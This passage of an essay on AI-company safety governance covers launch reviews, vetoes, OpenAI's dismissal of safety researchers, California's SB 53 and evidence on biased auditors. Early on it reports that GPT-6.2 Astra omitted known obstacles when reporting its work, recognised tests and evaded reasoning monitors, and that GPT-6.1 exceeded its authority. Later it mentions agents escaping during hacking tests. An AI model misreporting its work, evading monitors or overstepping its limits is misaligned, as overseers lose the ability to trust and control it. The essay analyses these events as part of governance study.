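OpenAI never released GPT-6.1. It planned to work on making its next models safer instead, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was still raising money.

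GPT-6.2 had a weakness in one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem called "Blocker Deception". Omitting an obstacle may be much less serious than what GPT-6.1 did, and OpenAI may have fixed the more dangerous problem, which was the model exceeding its authority. But Jain's published remarks mention a bar without giving a score for it, so a reader who has only those remarks can't tell whether GPT-6.2 cleared the bar that GPT-6.1 missed or whether OpenAI lowered it.

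The good results are also less reliable than they look. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 showed more signs than GPT-6 of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi argued that such tests grow more misleading over time, so a model that only matches its predecessor's scores has probably got worse.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who objected | Who decided | Route | Pressure | Known harm |
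| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Challenger*, 1986 | Thiokol's engineers | Thiokol's managers reversed the advice; NASA launched | Overruled | An unhappy customer and a launch due the next morning | Seven deaths |
| Bard, 2023 | Google's reviewers and other staff | Senior leaders, according to Gennai | Overruled, and relabelled as an experiment | Competition from ChatGPT and Bing | None documented |
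| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | OpenAI, reportedly | Microsoft | Bypassed | Unknown | None documented |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati, who doubted the exemption | Murati, who sent it for review | Upheld, after a false claim that it was exempt | Unknown | None documented |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's safety staff | OpenAI; no individual named | Upheld | A conference and competition, but also recent incidents | None; OpenAI did not release it |

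In three of these cases, part of the problem was whether and how information reached the people in charge. NASA's senior managers didn't know that the engineers had objected, an OpenAI director learned of the India test in an informal conversation, and Murati heard about the legal department's supposed decision from Altman. Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A warning can get weaker each time someone passes it on, even without bad intent, and a person who wants the launch may weaken it without noticing.

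### What such cases can prove

Publicly known cases are a poor sample of the times companies have overruled their reviewers. A manager who overrules a warning and turns out to be right is rarely investigated. The public knows about the argument over *Challenger* because seven people died, about Bard because employees talked to a reporter, and about Altman's conversation with Murati largely because of a lawsuit.

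Public reports can make overruling a safety warning look riskier than it is if harmful decisions are more likely to be reported than harmless ones. Suppose companies overrule 100 warnings, and ten of those decisions lead to harm. If the public hears about 80% of the harmful decisions and 5% of the harmless ones, it will hear of about 12 or 13 cases, and nearly two thirds of them will have ended badly. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that overruling a reviewer usually leads to harm, when it did so only one time in ten.

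A one-in-ten chance of harm may still be far too high. But the real rate can't be worked out from the published cases, which also leave out concerns that reviewers never raise. If Dana decides that nobody will listen and signs the form, there is no objection to leak. Companies also have a reason to publicise the reviews they uphold, so cancelled launches may be more visible than launches that should have been cancelled.

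The cases are even weaker evidence about motive. The commission had sworn testimony, written charts and access to nearly everyone who had been on the call, and people still disagree about whether Thiokol's managers gave in to pressure or sincerely applied standards that had slipped. Outsiders know far less about Google's leaders in 2023. Those leaders may have wanted to catch up with OpenAI so badly that they ignored a serious risk, or they may have read the evaluation carefully and thought a warning label was enough.

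A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible. Microsoft's test in India shows that a model can reach users before the company's safety board sees it. *Challenger* shows that experts can object almost unanimously without the people who give final approval finding out. A company can use these cases to check whether the same thing could happen to it, however rare it is elsewhere.

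A company would need its own records to learn how often its managers are right to overrule a warning. It could write down every objection to a test or release in the objector's own words, along with who made the decision and why. A year later, someone who took no part in the decision could record what happened, even if nothing did. If five of 50 overruled warnings had come true, the company could estimate that the true rate was between about 3% and 22%. It still wouldn't know what would have happened if it had released the models it held back, but it could keep testing some of them to find out whether the reviewers had been right.

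## Who inside the company can say no

A reviewer who objects to a launch can stop it only if she has the authority to do so or can reach somebody who does. Companies have given this authority to product teams, safety boards, single officers and committees of directors. These arrangements differ mainly in who appoints, pays and can remove the reviewers, and in what happens when they object.

### From the product team to the boardroom

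Meta leaves many of these decisions to the people who build the product. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of the risk reviews for its apps, including Instagram and WhatsApp. Until then, a team needed approval from human reviewers before it could ship an update. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire, an AI system immediately lists the risks and requirements, and the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements.

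Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and have people review new or complicated ones. This is sensible if the sorting works, because it gives reviewers more time for serious cases. But the sorting relies on answers from a team that wants to launch, and a product manager who doubts an automated approval has to object to her own project. Meta also considered automating AI safety reviews, according to documents NPR saw.

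An advisory board, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, at least separates the people who review a system from those who build it. If its members object, the chief executive can go ahead anyway, but the directors can read the recommendation he overrode.

A veto should make a safety board stronger, but it works only if nobody can release a model without the board's approval. Microsoft, for example, tested GPT-4 in India before the board it shared with OpenAI had approved it. A company could enforce the veto in software by keeping the model offline until the board enters its approval.

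On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can block a Risk Report that the chief executive wants to approve. Everybody knows which person signed, so it is harder to blame a committee afterwards. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder is hard to intimidate, but the founders also have a larger financial stake in the company than anyone else there. The officer's veto also applies to a report that covers several models, some of them already in use, which is not quite the same as a veto over a launch.

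Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more removed from the company's financial interests, and its members choose their own successors, according to Anthropic's 2023 description. But a Risk Report rarely needs the trust's approval. The trust mainly exerts influence by electing directors, who can replace the chief executive. Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without its members' consent.

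| Who can object | Who appoints them | Who pays for the work | What happens when they object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's product teams, for low-risk updates | Meta's managers | Meta | The team has to hold back its own product |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI | The chief executive decides, and the directors can reverse him |
| The board Microsoft shared with OpenAI | The two companies | The two companies | The release should wait, but Microsoft ran a test without clearance |
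| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Anthropic | The Risk Report lacks a required approval |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit | The company must supply reasonable staff and resources | The committee can halt the release |

In most of these arrangements, whoever appoints the reviewers can also replace them. A reviewer with a formal veto but no job security may object less freely than an adviser whose job is safe.

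### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal veto in the table, but when it was announced in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member at first. He left the committee later that year.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised itself so that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed this, and OpenAI made commitments to both. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee part of the nonprofit's board and requires a contract giving the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk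 thresholds. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend all the company's board meetings. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had in an interview that Fortune (2025) published, citing confidentiality. But in 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised the reorganisation, calls this testimony encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or it may mean that the delays were too short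 for anyone to mind.

The same group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, even though all its members are part-time directors. OpenAI also hasn't published what counts as a decision about "safety and security". Restarting the hacking tests on 7 July 2026 should surely count, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the agents' earlier escapes. If the committee hears about a model only shortly before release, it can't stop a dangerous test run before then.

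In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit had a year to find a second such director, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Two directors who had recently joined both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, ran companies that were OpenAI customers.

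The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined the committee and will attend the company's board meetings without a vote. He knows enough to question the evidence himself. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will now stay out of all model evaluations there and anything to do with OpenAI, so the government loses some of his help.

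The nonprofit has a financial interest too. Its stake in the company was worth nearly $200 billion in September, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the nonprofit about $2 billion. The rules stop directors from weighing shareholders' profits, but a director might sincerely believe that more money for the nonprofit serves its mission.

### Procedures that are meant to correct judgement

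A committee with a veto can still misread the evidence, and telling its members to be objective probably won't help. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this kind of instruction in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one that it doesn't. Without special instructions, both sides found the study they agreed with more convincing. Asking people to be as fair as a judge made no difference. But the bias disappeared when the researchers told people to ask, at each step, whether they would have given the same study the same rating if it had found the opposite.

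Dana could ask herself whether she would have accepted six crashed tasks if Heron had solved 21 of the others. The question takes little effort and targets asymmetric scrutiny, but it won't help if her summary leaves out the crashes. Asking for too many reasons can also backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the outcome had been predictable. Participants found it hard to think of ten, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few alternatives existed. A company should ask for two or three good reasons against a launch instead of a long list.

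In a premortem, a method developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that the launch has already failed, and each member writes down why. The idea draws on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. The researchers did not check whether the extra reasons were right. In a later experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, students who ran a premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than students who listed its pros and cons.

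Lowering confidence helps when a team is overconfident, but a premortem might also make people doubt a good plan. The premortem fails if the team files its list of possible reasons for failure and launches anyway. Someone should turn each serious reason into a test. If an engineer writes that criminals got around Heron's safeguards by splitting a request into harmless parts, the security team should try that before launch.

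Some companies appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a plan regardless of her own view. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with real dissenters in two papers published in 2001. In one, people who heard a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for what they already believed. In the other, groups with a real dissenter produced more original ideas than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the advocate personally held the view she had to argue. Perhaps people feel they have dealt with the objections once somebody has been assigned to argue them.

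A devil's advocate may be better than having no one argue against a decision. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply followed an expert's advice. But if someone at the company already disagrees, that person should make the case, because a colleague who is playing the role can stop as soon as the meeting gets uncomfortable.

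Reviewers also think differently depending on who will question them. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) that people examine their own reasoning most carefully when they know beforehand that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached their judgement and whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards that view, and people who have already taken a position defend it.

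Dana therefore shouldn't know what the chief executive thinks of Heron before she writes her assessment. But she can guess, because he has told investors the launch date. She could report first to a director who has said nothing about Heron and who will ask how she handled the crashes. However, Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability can make people pay more attention to irrelevant details. A director also can't hide his views for long if he questions the same reviewer about every model.

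### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff: researchers Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, and programme manager Jasmine Wang. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account from both sides.

Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that AI companies should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working on a problem. In August 2026 Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. Balesni said he had sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort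 to slow AI development.

Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said he had argued inside the company that METR wouldn't get enough access. Greenblatt worked on that investigation under contract to METR, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, *The Information* reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to *The Information*, and all three former employees deny sharing any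 with outsiders.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers, whom it did not name, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bell's *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'*. On 9 October, after they published a letter to its directors and safety committees, OpenAI added that it had found a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter". In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

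The three safety researchers OpenAI fired describe different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Scripps News).

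Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate, because a rival could use details of Astra's design. It says the use of Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and for many people in the industry they are, but they also removed records that might have cleared him. OpenAI may have strong evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secret it wants to protect or risking a lawsuit, but its statements would look much the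 same if its evidence were weak.

OpenAI's investigators may also have been sincere but biased. They could have judged a broken rule more harshly when the colleague who broke it had criticised the company. Balesni later said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. One way to check is to find out how OpenAI treated employees who had sent similar messages to outsiders about something other than safety. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for those records without making them public.

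OpenAI has faced this kind of accusation before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A company with valuable secrets will sometimes have to dismiss people for leaking them, so two disputes don't prove that OpenAI punishes critics.

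The dismissals could still discourage other staff. Suppose Dana would forfeit $1.5 million of unvested shares if she lost her job, and thinks there is a 5% chance that talking frankly to an outside evaluator would get her dismissed. Her expected loss is $75,000, and she gains nothing by speaking. Even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the dismissals, she doesn't know them, so her calculation is the same. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, called good rules on this "a key early test" of the company's intentions.

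The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what outside evaluators can see. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and by November it had signed agreements with four outside assessors.

Later that month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither article mentions the dismissals.

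### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of companies that build the most advanced AI models. A company may not punish them for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate or fix the problem. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and inform their officers and directors of reports at least every quarter.

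The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Dana would qualify, but an engineer on the product team who noticed the same crashes might not, and a contractor would not. Other California laws protect employees more broadly when they report something illegal, but releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal.

Dana must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53, for example by ignoring the safety framework the law makes it publish. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The risk that Heron would help thieves steal $20 million would not meet that definition.

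A company can therefore narrow whistleblower protection by promising less. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and left out some promises from its older Preparedness Framework, including one to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level. An employee who reported that OpenAI had broken this promise might have to show a catastrophic danger, because breaking it alone might not violate the law.

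SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, because outside evaluators and journalists are not on its list of people who can receive protected warnings. It may have covered the warnings he says he gave inside OpenAI, if he gave them to someone on the list and they concerned a serious enough danger. He would have to show that those warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed him anyway. To do that, it would have to show a court the evidence it has kept private.

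### Would a veto make reviewers too cautious?

A reviewer who clears a model that causes a disaster will be widely blamed, but few people will ever find out if she blocks a safe one. Critics of vetoes therefore expect reviewers to say no too often. Suppose a reviewer would lose $2 million in future earnings for clearing a dangerous model and $100,000 for needlessly delaying a safe one. If she considered only her own interests, she would block any model with more than about a 4.8% chance of being dangerous.

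Whether this is too cautious depends on the size of the possible harm. In the earlier invented example, the possible harm was $1 billion and the right limit was about 1%, so Dana would be too lenient. If the worst outcome were $50 million of harm, the limit would be about 17%, and she would block many models that the company should release. This is a good reason to reserve vetoes for severe risks and leave minor faults to the product team.

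Drug regulators have the same problem. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat compared the usual US standard of proof for new drugs with one that balances the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They found in 2019 that the usual standard was too strict for some of the deadliest diseases, including pancreatic cancer, but too lax for some milder ones. A regulator with a veto can therefore be too cautious about some drugs and not cautious enough about others if it holds them all to a single standard.

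A veto can also turn a reviewer into a scapegoat. After Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the car's operator but not the company, although Uber had made the operator almost the only safeguard. An AI company could similarly give a reviewer a veto but only two days and an incomplete report, then blame her for approving the release. Reviewers should be able to withhold a verdict when they haven't had enough time or evidence, and the model should stay unreleased until they give one.

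To limit overcaution, the company could let Dana's objection delay the launch for only 14 days. In that time, she would have to name a test result that would change her mind, and the product team could run the test. If they still disagreed, the directors' committee would decide. Dana could then raise a doubt without having to defend it indefinitely, and the product lead wouldn't face an open-ended delay because of one person's doubt.

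### Overruling a reviewer in writing

A chief executive who overrules a reviewer should have to explain why in writing and send the explanation to the board before the launch. For Heron, he might write:

> Dana objects to releasing Heron on 3 March because six of the 50 hacking tasks crashed and nobody has rerun them. I have decided to release it anyway. I believe Heron would solve no more than two of the six, which would keep it below our limit of 20. A rerun would take four days, and I have promised a customer delivery on 4 March. I own 2% of the company.

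Any director who reads this will ask why the customer can't wait four days. The chief executive may well ask himself the same question as he writes, and order the rerun. Dana should add her own account so that the directors don't have to rely on his summary of her objection. If he writes only after the launch, Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest that he will mostly defend what he has done.

The directors also need a rule for overrides made shortly before a launch. The simplest rule is to delay the launch until at least one director from the safety committee has read both accounts and agreed to proceed. The directors should also count the overrides, because ten in a year, even if each has a reasonable explanation, may mean that the company no longer takes its reviewers seriously.

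None of this will work if the chief executive can dismiss Dana the following week. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, advised in 2015 that a bank's board or its risk committee should approve any dismissal of the chief risk officer, and that the bank should disclose the dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. An AI company could similarly require its directors' safety committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who reviews its models or works with outside evaluators. The committee would have to act quickly when it suspected a leak, and the company could suspend the person's access in the meantime. If OpenAI had had such a rule in October, Kolter's committee would have examined the evidence against Balesni, Korbak and Wang before they lost their jobs, and their colleagues would have had more to judge by than two conflicting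 statements.

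## Choosing and paying an outside reviewer

An AI developer's chief executive can't fire a reviewer who works for somebody else, but he can decide not to hire her again. If she depends on the developer for her next contract, she has some of the same reasons as an employee to conclude that its model is safe. Outside review of AI models is only a few years old, so the best evidence on what keeps reviewers honest comes from pollution control, courts, accounting and medicine.

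### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the factory three times, measures the pollution in its wastewater and smoke, and reports to the state regulator. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if factories neither chose nor paid their auditors.

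The original system already barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for an inaccurate report. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

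The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for two years, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
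- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked some factories under the original system. Auditors at these factories had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 93% of factories complied, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded the limit. For nearly three quarters of the factories, the auditors had reported readings just below the limit, which showed compliance without attracting attention.

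Under the new system, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common, though auditors still reported too many factories as just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at factories that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under the new system than in the other group. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. It depended partly on a few very dirty factories under the original system, and shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

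The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a factory or ordered its power disconnected in over 70% of cases when the factory exceeded the limit by more than ten times, but in under 10% of cases when it was less than 50% over. Honest review may therefore change little at an AI company if a bad report has no consequences.

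The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody rechecks the readings, a factory can bribe even a randomly assigned auditor. If factories still choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks. The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, but called these numbers far from definitive.

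Two years is also too short to show whether auditors stay honest under such a system. The regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but had not introduced the on-site rechecks by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In *Other important issues*, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found that some pollution data didn't match the regulator's own inspections, and that the public couldn't read the reports. The review didn't test whether auditors had falsified anything, and its sample included refineries and power plants, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted.

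In August 2025 India introduced national rules for environmental auditors (Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors*). The rules provide for auditors to be assigned at random and forbid them to have financial or family ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs repeat audits by regulators and a central fund to pay auditors, so that companies don't pay them directly. Governments seem to find it easier to change who chooses the auditor than to pay for checks on the auditor's work.

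### Experts who thought a side had hired them

The Gujarat auditors often reported numbers they must have known were false. A reviewer can also favour her client while believing that she is impartial. In US courts, psychologists hired by the prosecution tend to rate offenders as more dangerous than psychologists hired by the defence do. But lawyers look for experts who already favour their side, so court records alone can't show whether being hired changes an expert's judgement. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes the same point about most of the research.

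To separate the two explanations, Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. They randomly deceived some into believing that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the researchers recruited experienced, practising experts by offering free training.

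Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a difference that large means a prosecution expert would give a higher score than a defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. On a psychopathy checklist with a maximum of 40 points, the two groups differed by about 3 points, and nearly a third of opposing pairs differed by more than 6, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. The experts still considered themselves unbiased after the researchers showed them how their scores compared.

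The difference was smaller on a more structured test that left less to the expert's judgement (Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training*). This fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, and suggests that outside review of an AI model is also most vulnerable to bias where the reviewer has to make judgements that the test scores don't settle.

The experiment found this bias in only some experts, and later results are less consistent. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 people a summary of a child abuse case and told each one that the defence, the child's side or the court had hired them. The three groups' final ratings of the child's credibility didn't differ significantly, but participants working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the child's statement than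 those working for the child's side. More than half of the participants were students, so experienced experts might behave differently.

Half of the participants also used a method developed for intelligence analysts, in which they fill in a table comparing every piece of evidence with several explanations. It made no significant difference. In an earlier study that Otzipka and Volbert describe, telling people to consider evidence on both sides didn't remove the bias either. A company that hires a reviewer shouldn't expect a good checklist to make her independent.

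### Accountants and drug companies

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, and those accounts leave a lot of room for judgement. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that auditors are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. They called this process "moral seduction".

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people with a conflict of interest believe what they say. They gave participants clear incentives to be objective and compared their public statements with their private judgements. Affiliation with an interested party biased both in a similar way, so the participants apparently believed their own biased assessments. The bias could be stronger in real auditors, because an auditor may work with a client for years,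 while an experiment can create an affiliation in minutes. It could also be weaker, because auditors have training and professional standards.

According to Martin's summary, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that penalties and disclosure were not enough to correct this kind of bias, and that the system had to change. The Gujarat experiment partly supports them, because auditors reported differently once the factory no longer chose or paid them. But many of those auditors were probably lying rather than deceiving themselves, and lying is easier than self-deception to correct with financial incentives and rechecks.

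Credit ratings provide some evidence from a real market. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), covered 75 papers on drug and medical device studies. It found that studies paid for by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

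The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often (ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98), though this finding came from only six papers. Lundh and colleagues wrote that standard checks of a study's quality couldn't explain the bias they found. A reader who checked only whether an AI evaluator had run its tests properly might miss a similar problem.

Sponsorship of these studies wasn't random. Companies may pay for trials of the products most likely to work, in which case some of the difference isn't bias. WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* also notes that 19 papers measured the size of the products' benefits, but reported it in ways too different to combine. Sponsorship doesn't guarantee favorable results either. Drug companies supported nearly all of Kaplan and Irvin's later heart trials, most of which had disappointing results.

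### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

A regulator that lacks staff can let a company's own employees do part of the review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this with aircraft makers, which pay certain employees to check designs on the FAA's behalf. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes the practice as nearly universal in manufacturing.

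When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, some of its employees acted for the FAA. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved software called MCAS, which was meant to make the plane handle better but repeatedly pushed its nose down. A US House committee investigated for 18 months. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the committee's report named five main problems, including pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and the conflicting loyalties of the employees who acted for the FAA.

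The committee documented several cases in which these employees didn't tell the FAA about something that could have made the plane safer. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design enough to address them (Business Jet Traveler). He may have thought telling his employer was enough, and other reviewers who answer to both a regulator and the company that pays them could think the same.

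Full-time regulators sometimes gave in to Boeing too. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Those experts already worked for the government, so putting every reviewer on the public payroll wouldn't have solved this.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in February 2021 that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the employees acting for the FAA were independent enough. Congress had already passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Aircraft makers still pay the employees who act for the FAA, but the law requires the FAA to approve them and forbids company managers to interfere with their work.

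The crashes don't prove that delegated review is worse than the alternatives. Many safe aircraft have gone through a similar process, and *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, also blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions. But a regulator that lets an AI company's employees review its models should at least hear those employees' objections directly, without relying on managers to pass them on.

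### When softening a report pays

A simple calculation shows why Gujarat's old safeguards weren't enough. A reviewer who cares only about money will soften a report if the future work she would gain is worth more than the chance of exposure multiplied by what exposure would cost her. If *V* is the value of the work, *p* the chance of exposure and *L* the loss, she will soften it when

*V* > *p* × *L*.

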